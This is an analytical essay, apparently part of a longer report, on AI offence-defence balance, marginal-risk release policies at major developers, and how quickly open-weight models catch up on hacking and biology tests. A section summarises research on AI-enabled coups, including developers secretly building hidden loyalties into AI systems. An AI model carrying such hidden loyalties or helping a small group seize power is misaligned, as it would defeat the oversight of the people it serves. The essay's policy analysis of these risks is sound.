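In other conflicts, growth on both sides may never favour the defender. If 100 missiles attack a warship and each has a 10% chance of getting past the ship's defensive missiles, about 10 get through. With 1,000 missiles on each side, about 100 do. The defender could reverse this trend only by filling the air with so many missiles that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the defensive missiles would interfere with each other.

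Their software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), which studies attacks on AI systems themselves, shows why this assumption matters. If the number of possible attacks is finite, defenders will eventually block all of them, provided that each unresolved attack keeps having some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates do not undo the repairs. If new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders may still block each one eventually but never have all of them blocked at the same time.

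Suppose a program has 100 flaws and engineers have a 10% chance of fixing any given flaw each month. About eight flaws remain after two years, and probably none after five. But if programmers also add five new flaws a month, the number settles at around 50. Every old flaw eventually disappears, as the relative view predicts, but an attacker who can find the new ones always has something to exploit.

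### When both sides speed up

AI also affects how quickly people find, exploit and repair flaws. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model unrepaired flaws as customers waiting in a queue. When AI makes both attack and defence four times as fast, the typical number of unrepaired flaws stays the same, as the relative view would predict. When only attackers use AI, that number nearly doubles and the rate of exploitation rises more than sixfold, from 2.06 to 13.23 per unit of time.

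Even in the balanced case, if everything happens four times as fast, the number of open flaws on any given day would stay the same, but the number of exploits per year would quadruple.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, has a worse result. In its model, attackers also attract other attackers, for example by sharing methods, so the number targeting a flaw can grow until somebody repairs it. The attackers' growth rate is the rate at which each attacker attracts others minus the rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave. The defender has to discover each flaw and then patch it. The effective patching rate is the rate at which engineers can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The expected number of exploits is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the discovery rate and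 the effective patching rate.

In the paper's example, AI doubles each attacker's power to attract others, the rate at which new attackers arrive independently, and the defender's rates of discovery and patching.

| | Before AI | After both sides double their capability |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' growth rate | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
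| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

Both sides improved by the same factor, but the attackers' growth rate more than tripled while the discovery rate only doubled. Patching became six times as fast, but this did not help because engineers cannot patch a flaw they have not discovered. The average is unbounded because rare flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps growing, not because every flaw attracts endless attacks.

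The two models give different results mainly because Cosandal and colleagues hold fixed the rates at which new flaws appear and attackers leave. If those rates had doubled too, everything would have happened twice as fast and the expected number of exploits would have stayed at 34. The unbounded result also depends on attackers' interest lasting. In a second version of their model, interest in a flaw fades with time, which is more realistic for most flaws. So equal progress preserves the balance only if it speeds up every part of the process equally, and there is little reason to expect that. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also finds that equal progress can help attackers. In its model of the financial system, they already have the advantage in rare system-wide crises, and this advantage compounds as both sides improve.

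### Turning a lead into protection

Better models protect people only if defenders can use them to build defenses and deploy those defenses wherever attackers might strike. The best models must also stay ahead, which they will not if capability has a ceiling that other models can reach.

Turning capability into protection is hard because a defender has to keep the system running. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper about cybersecurity agents and European law, cites 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But when the defenders also had to keep their systems available and prevent every intrusion, their advantage was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but that claim is too strong because 23 contests may be too few to reveal a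 real difference.

Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because no standard methods exist for assuring their quality. An attacker whose tool fails can usually try again, but a hospital may lose its records if its security tool fails.

Protection is also uneven. Woodward and Rogoyski point to poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face better-equipped attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. When tested, Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits against V8, but it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with weak defences in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker with an inferior model can therefore look for a poorly defended target, which a high average level of defence does little to protect.

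Governments can also cut defenders off from the best models. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned on July 1. Defenders who relied on the best models lost access for over two weeks, but attackers could keep using open-weight models they had downloaded, because nobody can switch those off in this way.

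A head start helps little if defenders are slow to use it. In one of Commey's examples, selected defenders get a model a year before its public release. They take two years on average to deploy protection, while sophisticated attackers take three months on average to get an equivalent model some other way. A given defender has only an 11% chance of finishing before attackers get a model, and a longer head start would hardly change this.

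The best models can lose their lead if performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that recognise handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The leaders had almost nothing left to gain, so others could catch up. If the same happened with models for attack and defence, a five-point gap would shrink to zero, and the attacker's chance of success in the invented formula above would rise from 9% to 50%.

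The formula is probably too simple, because a ceiling on capability can help either attackers or defenders. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a defender who has found every flaw is completely safe from an equally capable attacker. But in a field where equal capability favours attack, once attackers catch up, defenders no longer have a lead to offset that advantage. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with preventing or withstanding the attack, matters most near a ceiling. They add that large developers might keep some advantage even there, because they can afford to run more copies of a model, or faster ones.

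### Why software fits the view better than biology

Engineers can send a finished software repair to millions of computers, often within days, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and vaccinating most of the population took much longer. Because the design took only days, a better AI model could have saved very little time at that stage.

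The defender's delay, *M* in the earlier formula, can be a few weeks for a well-maintained browser, but it may be a year or more for a vaccine, however capable the defender's model is. If a vaccine takes that long and attackers are only months behind the frontier, *M* is greater than the attackers' lag, *L*, and the defender's apparent lead gives no protection. Old control systems in factories and power grids have delays closer to a vaccine's than a browser's.

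Finding protection against a threat may also be harder than creating it. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. A toxic agent needs only one way to disrupt the body, while a cure has to stop it without causing serious harm. A fixed lead in general capability therefore doesn't guarantee that defenders will find protection in time.

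Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but their general model can help in thinking about them. In it, growth on both sides eventually favours the defender if full protection at any one point nearly always stops an attack there, and if the defender can eventually protect every point. Software could meet both conditions because a program has a limited number of flaws. With pathogens, each possible disease is a separate point, and defenders could not prepare a specific vaccine for every one. The second condition would hold only if protection worked against many pathogens at once.

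Toner considers the relative view, giving the examples of GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking and vaccines developed with Claude 5 against viruses engineered with Claude 4. Toner replies that this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats better models as one of several ways to use the adaptation buffer, alongside measures that need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment. The reply is convincing for biology, where the main delays come after the design stage. In cybersecurity, frontier models could do much more of the defensive work, but only for organisations able to use them.

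### When the lead is itself the danger

So far the attacker has had the weaker model, but the danger is very different if a small group with the best models wants to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people to command soldiers, run ministries and persuade or intimidate the public. Sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, so a few people, or even one, might be able to take over an established democracy.

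One path they describe depends directly on a lead. Senior people in an AI company or a government could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. They could use it to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup. The same AI would give them much less of an advantage if courts, legislatures, journalists and rival companies had equally good systems.

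The usual argument about lag reverses if the attacker is the group with the frontier model, because its advantage over everyone else, *rL*, grows with the lag. In the invented formula, halving a five-point gap lowers the leader's chance of success against the followers from 91% to 76%, but raises the followers' chance of success against a defender with the frontier model from 9% to 24%. So wider access can reduce the risk of a coup while increasing the risk from terrorists or criminals.

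Faster progress also turns the same lag in time into a larger gap in capability. If AI began to speed up its own development and the frontier rose four times as fast, a four-month lag would equal a gap of about 19 points instead of five. A company that had never been more than a few months ahead could then gain a decisive advantage over its rivals and its government.

Sharing the best models would not remove the danger entirely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and developers who secretly build such loyalties into systems for others to use. A head of state who commanded an army of loyal robots might not need a better model than anybody else. The paper recommends countering these dangers with rules on how governments and companies may use AI, and with audits for hidden loyalties.

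Developers can also widen access without releasing their models openly. The paper recommends that they share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This could give other institutions the means to resist a coup without giving every potential terrorist the same capability. It would work only if those institutions were independent and could not easily lose their access. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can withdraw it.

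Commey's model includes part of this trade-off by counting losses that can result from keeping an AI model under control, including from political capture. Commey compares release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access is the best policy in 25.8% of the combinations where these losses are smallest and in 12.7% of those where they are largest. The percentages describe the chosen assumptions rather than the real world, but the drop shows that an assessment limited to outside attackers can make exclusive control look safer than it is.

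## The view that risk is what a model adds to what is already available

On the marginal-risk view, a developer should count only the risk that its model adds. Withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from a search engine, a textbook or another model, but it still deprives researchers, small companies and defenders of the model.

The idea entered the debate about open-weight models mainly through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). One of its examples is that an open-weight model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. Two studies from early 2024 had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Both tested models far weaker than today's, so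 they are better evidence for the method of comparing models with existing sources than for any conclusion about current risk.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the comparison into six steps, and apply them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, criminal groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
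| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping already make such images, and people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 |
| Describe existing defences | Defenders search their own software and add several layers of protection | Platforms remove known images, but the tools are everywhere |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open-weight models | Non-experts can use models adapted to show a specific person, and have caused real harm |
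| Ask how easily defences could improve | Defenders can use the same models | Limiting the spread of the models is generally not feasible, because many run on a phone or laptop |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will keep misusing models already released, even if later ones have safeguards |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The second case shows that the marginal-risk view does not justify every release. The conclusion in the first case depends on the assumption, discussed in the last section, that defenders stay ahead. Applying the same six steps today might lead to a different conclusion, because Kimi K3 has since successfully attacked a simulated corporate network. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes.

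They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six did not complete all the steps, but noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. These gaps matter for the burden of proof because a lack of good evidence that a model adds risk is not good evidence that it adds none, and nobody can recall an open-weight model if evidence of risk emerges later. The method can't decide a release on its own, since it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover threats nobody has thought of.

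### Choosing a baseline

A developer can measure added risk against a world without AI, the models of some fixed past year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can affect the result more than the measurement itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of novices could complete a dangerous task without AI and 2% could with the models of 2023. A developer then releases four models, each raising the success rate by another three percentage points, and its closest competitor is always one percentage point behind.

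| Release | Novices who succeed with it | Points added to no AI | Points added to the models of 2023 | Points added to the developer's previous model | Points added to the competitor's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 8% | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 11% | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 14% | 13 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

If the developer accepts at most five added percentage points, the second release is too dangerous under either fixed baseline. Adding five points to 1% or 2% gives a ceiling of 6% or 7%, which stays the same no matter what anyone releases. So a limit on marginal risk over a fixed baseline is an absolute threshold expressed as a difference.

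No release exceeds the limit under the other two baselines, because each release raises the starting point for the next. A developer that uses its own previous model as the baseline could also make each step look smaller by releasing more often. If it split each release in the table into three, every model would add only one point.

Fixed baselines have problems too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that they could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It adds that real threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Fixed baselines probably also make measurement harder, because a trial with a 2023 baseline has to keep its control group away from every later model, which is difficult now that search engines include AI answers.

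Developers have not settled on one baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that their policies did not consistently specify which one they used, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists all the main types in use, with no shared standard. Two companies can therefore both report a small marginal risk and mean very different things. A single company can also use more than one baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) judges help with new biological and chemical weapons against the best models of 2023, but allows comparisons with current competitors in decisions about whether to proceed.

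### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal risk in deciding whether to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. It gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little to intervene once people had downloaded the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could modify the larger version until it reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires strong safeguards, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

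To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a version they had made as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They first compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. On their four main biology benchmarks, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the two were about equal on average. The worst-case version did worse than o3 in hacking competitions, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

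The worst-case version was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. It scored about three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access on the SecureBio tests. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was available but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

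The comparison with o3 was in effect a test against an absolute threshold, because o3 was a useful reference only if High was a meaningful fixed level. The comparison with other open-weight models was a test of marginal risk. The release passed both tests, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if the results had differed. In July 2025 OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If gpt-oss had been as capable as ChatGPT Agent, and a rival had already published an equally capable model, the absolute test would have counted against release and the marginal test in favour of it.

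Some results also had margins of error several percentage points wide, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues did not make worst-case versions of the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. But they may also have failed to bring out everything gpt-oss was capable of, which would lead them to underestimate how much it added.

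Even so, the study was more thorough than most. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. The framework also says that a single comparison at release is not enough, because users can later modify a model in ways that change the risk. It recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation.

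### Competitors as the baseline

Some companies have gone further and made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined these policies in work for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of the frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

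The May 2025 version of Anthropic's clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the American government to act. The first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments.

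OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a section headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it has set itself conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
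- announce the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Both companies gave the same basic justification, that protecting a model prevents little harm if a terrorist can already use an unprotected one of equal capability. Safeguards also cost money and take time, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind, although none of the frameworks lists this as a reason.

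The other clauses are less detailed. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker deprived of one could use the other.

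### Whether a second unprotected model adds risk

The justification requires a company to know a lot about its rivals. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic could not be certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it would know even less about a rival's model. Published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and companies keep some safeguards secret. A company that wants to cut costs also has a motive to overestimate a rival's capability and underestimate its safeguards, since both errors would help justify weakening the company's own safeguards.

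Even with perfect information, a second unprotected model adds nothing only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely because models have different strengths. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, 60 of them know of a rival's unprotected model and can run it, and anyone who gets help has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.6. If a better-known company then removes its safeguards, the other 40 get help too and the expected number rises to 1, even though the second model is no more capable than the first.

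A blog post titled *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the idea of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory whose risky virus research has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, or about 11% per year. With ten such laboratories, the chance of at least one pandemic in a year would be about 70%, and an eleventh would raise it to about 73%. The eleventh laboratory is as careless as the others, but its marginal risk looks small, mainly because the others already make a pandemic so likely.

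The analogy fits accidents better than misuse, because each laboratory can cause a pandemic independently, whereas an attacker who already has one suitable model may not need another. But it does identify a weakness in the marginal-risk view, under which a company's responsibility shrinks as its rivals behave worse. Some courts have rejected this reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

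Comparing a system with others can improve safety. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next one. The competitor clauses work in the other direction, because the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone, which Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. The danger is greater without common rules, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found none for open-weight releases, so one company could publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

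### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards. But the reasoning behind the clause now shapes the whole policy. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if careful ones paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

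The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping at least its current protections against models helping with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Its recommendations for the industry include stronger measures for more capable models, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those measures alone.

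Marginal risk now comes with more disclosure. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must explain:

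- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how the comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it expects from going ahead;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, approval must come from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) as well as from executives.

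Anthropic also made some commitments that depend on competitors but raise its safety standards. They mostly concern models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic alone has such a model, or is clearly about to, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them. Neither commitment applies if a competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards, which is the case the old clause addressed. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover.

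In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied to this kind of criticism that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both are right about the texts, since the older policy promised acceptable absolute risk but contained an exception for careless rivals. The newer policy makes fewer promises but requires Anthropic to explain publicly when it relies on comparisons.

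OpenAI changed less. When it published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework, which includes a section on marginal risk, remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

### How small additions accumulate

A series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each one adds little. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". If a rule allows each new model to add up to 5% to the risk from everything already available, and each one adds the full 5%, then after *n* releases total risk is 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> times its original level.

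| Releases | Total risk, with the original level as 100 | Does the latest release add more than 5% to what was available? | Is total risk more than 15% above the original level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | No | No |
| 2 | 110 | No | No |
| 3 | 116 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 163 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 208 | No | Yes |

Total risk has doubled by the fifteenth release without anyone breaking the rule. A cap of 15% over the original level would have stopped the third release. Because the rule applies per model, not per year, five developers that each released three models a year would double the risk in one year.

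Tightening the rule would only slow the process. At 1% per release, doubling takes 70 releases. A tighter rule would also be hard to enforce. A test with a margin of error of several percentage points cannot reliably detect an addition of 1% or even 5%, so a long series of models could each appear to add nothing.

The example assumes that every release adds the full 5%, which is probably too pessimistic. A model that only duplicates an existing one may add almost nothing, as Wallace and colleagues found for gpt-oss on most biology tests. Defences can also reduce risk between releases. If they cut it by 5% each time, total risk would fall very slightly, because 1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1. A marginal rule is therefore safe in the long run only if something else keeps lowering the baseline.

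Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own approach and warned that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical capability in small steps.

A cap on total risk would prevent this, but it treats developers unequally. The first two in the table can release their models and the third can't, although all three increase risk by the same percentage. The third could fairly object that withholding its model leaves the world with 95% of the risk it would otherwise have had, while everyone loses the model's benefits. On the absolute view, the third developer should still withhold its model, because the fourth developer and the fifteenth could make the same objection. No single company can enforce such a cap, which is partly why Anthropic wants outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all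 leading developers.

Once total risk reaches the cap, the options for reducing it depend on how developers released the earlier models. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it, which lowers total risk and makes room for other models, but nobody can do this with a model that people have already downloaded. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For open-weight models, that reduction would have to come from better defences or from controls on the other things an attacker needs.

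## How fast a fixed capability becomes cheap

A capability that only the best model has today can become cheap in several ways, each at a different speed. A developer can publish an open-weight model that has it, engineers can make such a model run on a smaller machine, and the costs of running and training one can fall. Training costs limit only people who want to build their own model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

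Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that open-weight models lag by an average of four months is rough. The lag corresponds to eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. The same gap can therefore represent four months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time. Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored about 152, but the plausible range is from 148, slightly below GPT-5, to 159, slightly above GPT-5.5.

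The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for novices with a technical background and others for experts with over ten years' experience. It also had models attack simulated networks. Attacking the main network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

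GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the main simulated network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly overstate their lag. But the narrower gap may not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the open-weight models in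 the comparison had only caught up with models from before those jumps.

CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry assessed a later model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when each major open-weight release matched it.

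| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
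| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Raschka, general ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Raschka, general ability | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 appears in the table four times, with lags from four months to nearly seven, so much of the difference between estimates comes from the tests. The results also differ on which field has the longer lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch AI's figures show open-weight models further behind in hacking.

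The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka's figure of 64 days is for the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, when its lag was shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and by December 3 it had reached 93 days. If each new open-weight leader arrived 64 days behind and stayed in the lead for 90 days, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109. An average over several months will therefore be longer than a release-day figure, even if both come from the same data.

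Open-weight models also trail the frontier by more on private questions, which nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, they were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers probably train on some public questions, by accident or on purpose, and favour methods that raise well-known scores. The private gap may be slightly exaggerated, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes work less well. But an attacker's task is more like a private test than a public one, so public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they would be in practice.

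All these lags start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the full delay between a capability first existing and becoming freely available is longer. Defenders can use that extra time only if the developer warns them or gives them access.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive tasks. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

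### From data centres to gaming computers

A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people's computers. In 2025 Epoch AI studied models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The largest had about 33 billion parameters. Epoch AI found that these models matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a combined index, and a ranking based on users' votes. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

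A given small model's lag can depend heavily on how it is measured. Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, was about level on GPQA Diamond with a version of GPT-4 from 16 months earlier, but in the users' ranking it was ahead of GPT-4o, which was then ten months old. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the lag on benchmarks.

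Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* again gives the lag as a year or less, and adds that billions of people have access to models that run on a personal computer. That number is too high for the models in this comparison, which need a $2,500 graphics card that few personal computers have.

The lag does not appear to have changed much as of early 2026. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, o3 had passed that score ten months earlier, in April 2025. Qwen 3.5 Flash is a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, and a model of that size can fit on the same graphics card when compressed. This is only a rough check because it relies on a single model, whose score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151.

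The largest open-weight models are far too big for a gaming computer. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it takes up 550 gigabytes, and the graphics card has only 32 gigabytes of memory. Someone would need at least 18 cards, costing about $45,000, just to hold the model. If a dangerous capability needs a model of that size, it will reach gaming computers only after somebody builds a much smaller model that also has it. Developers have repeatedly built smaller models that match the general ability of larger ones, but this may be harder for skills that depend on a large store of specialised facts.

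An attacker doesn't have to own the hardware, because many companies rent out chips or sell access to open-weight models. But those companies can keep records and cut off a customer, whereas nobody can monitor a model on a private computer.

### The falling price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. They collected the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025, and calculated what each model cost to complete whole tests in science, mathematics and software engineering. They based their estimate on the models that offered the best score for their price at the time.

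Some earlier estimates put the fall in price as high as a thousandfold a year. They used the price per token, the word fragment by which companies charge for AI, so they missed that newer models often write far more tokens to answer the same question. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value for money, the yearly fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

Part of the fall in price comes from competition rather than better technology. Any company can host an open-weight model, so the model's price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight prices to separate the causes of the decline, and estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost about threefold a year. Cheaper hardware and narrower profit margins account for the rest.

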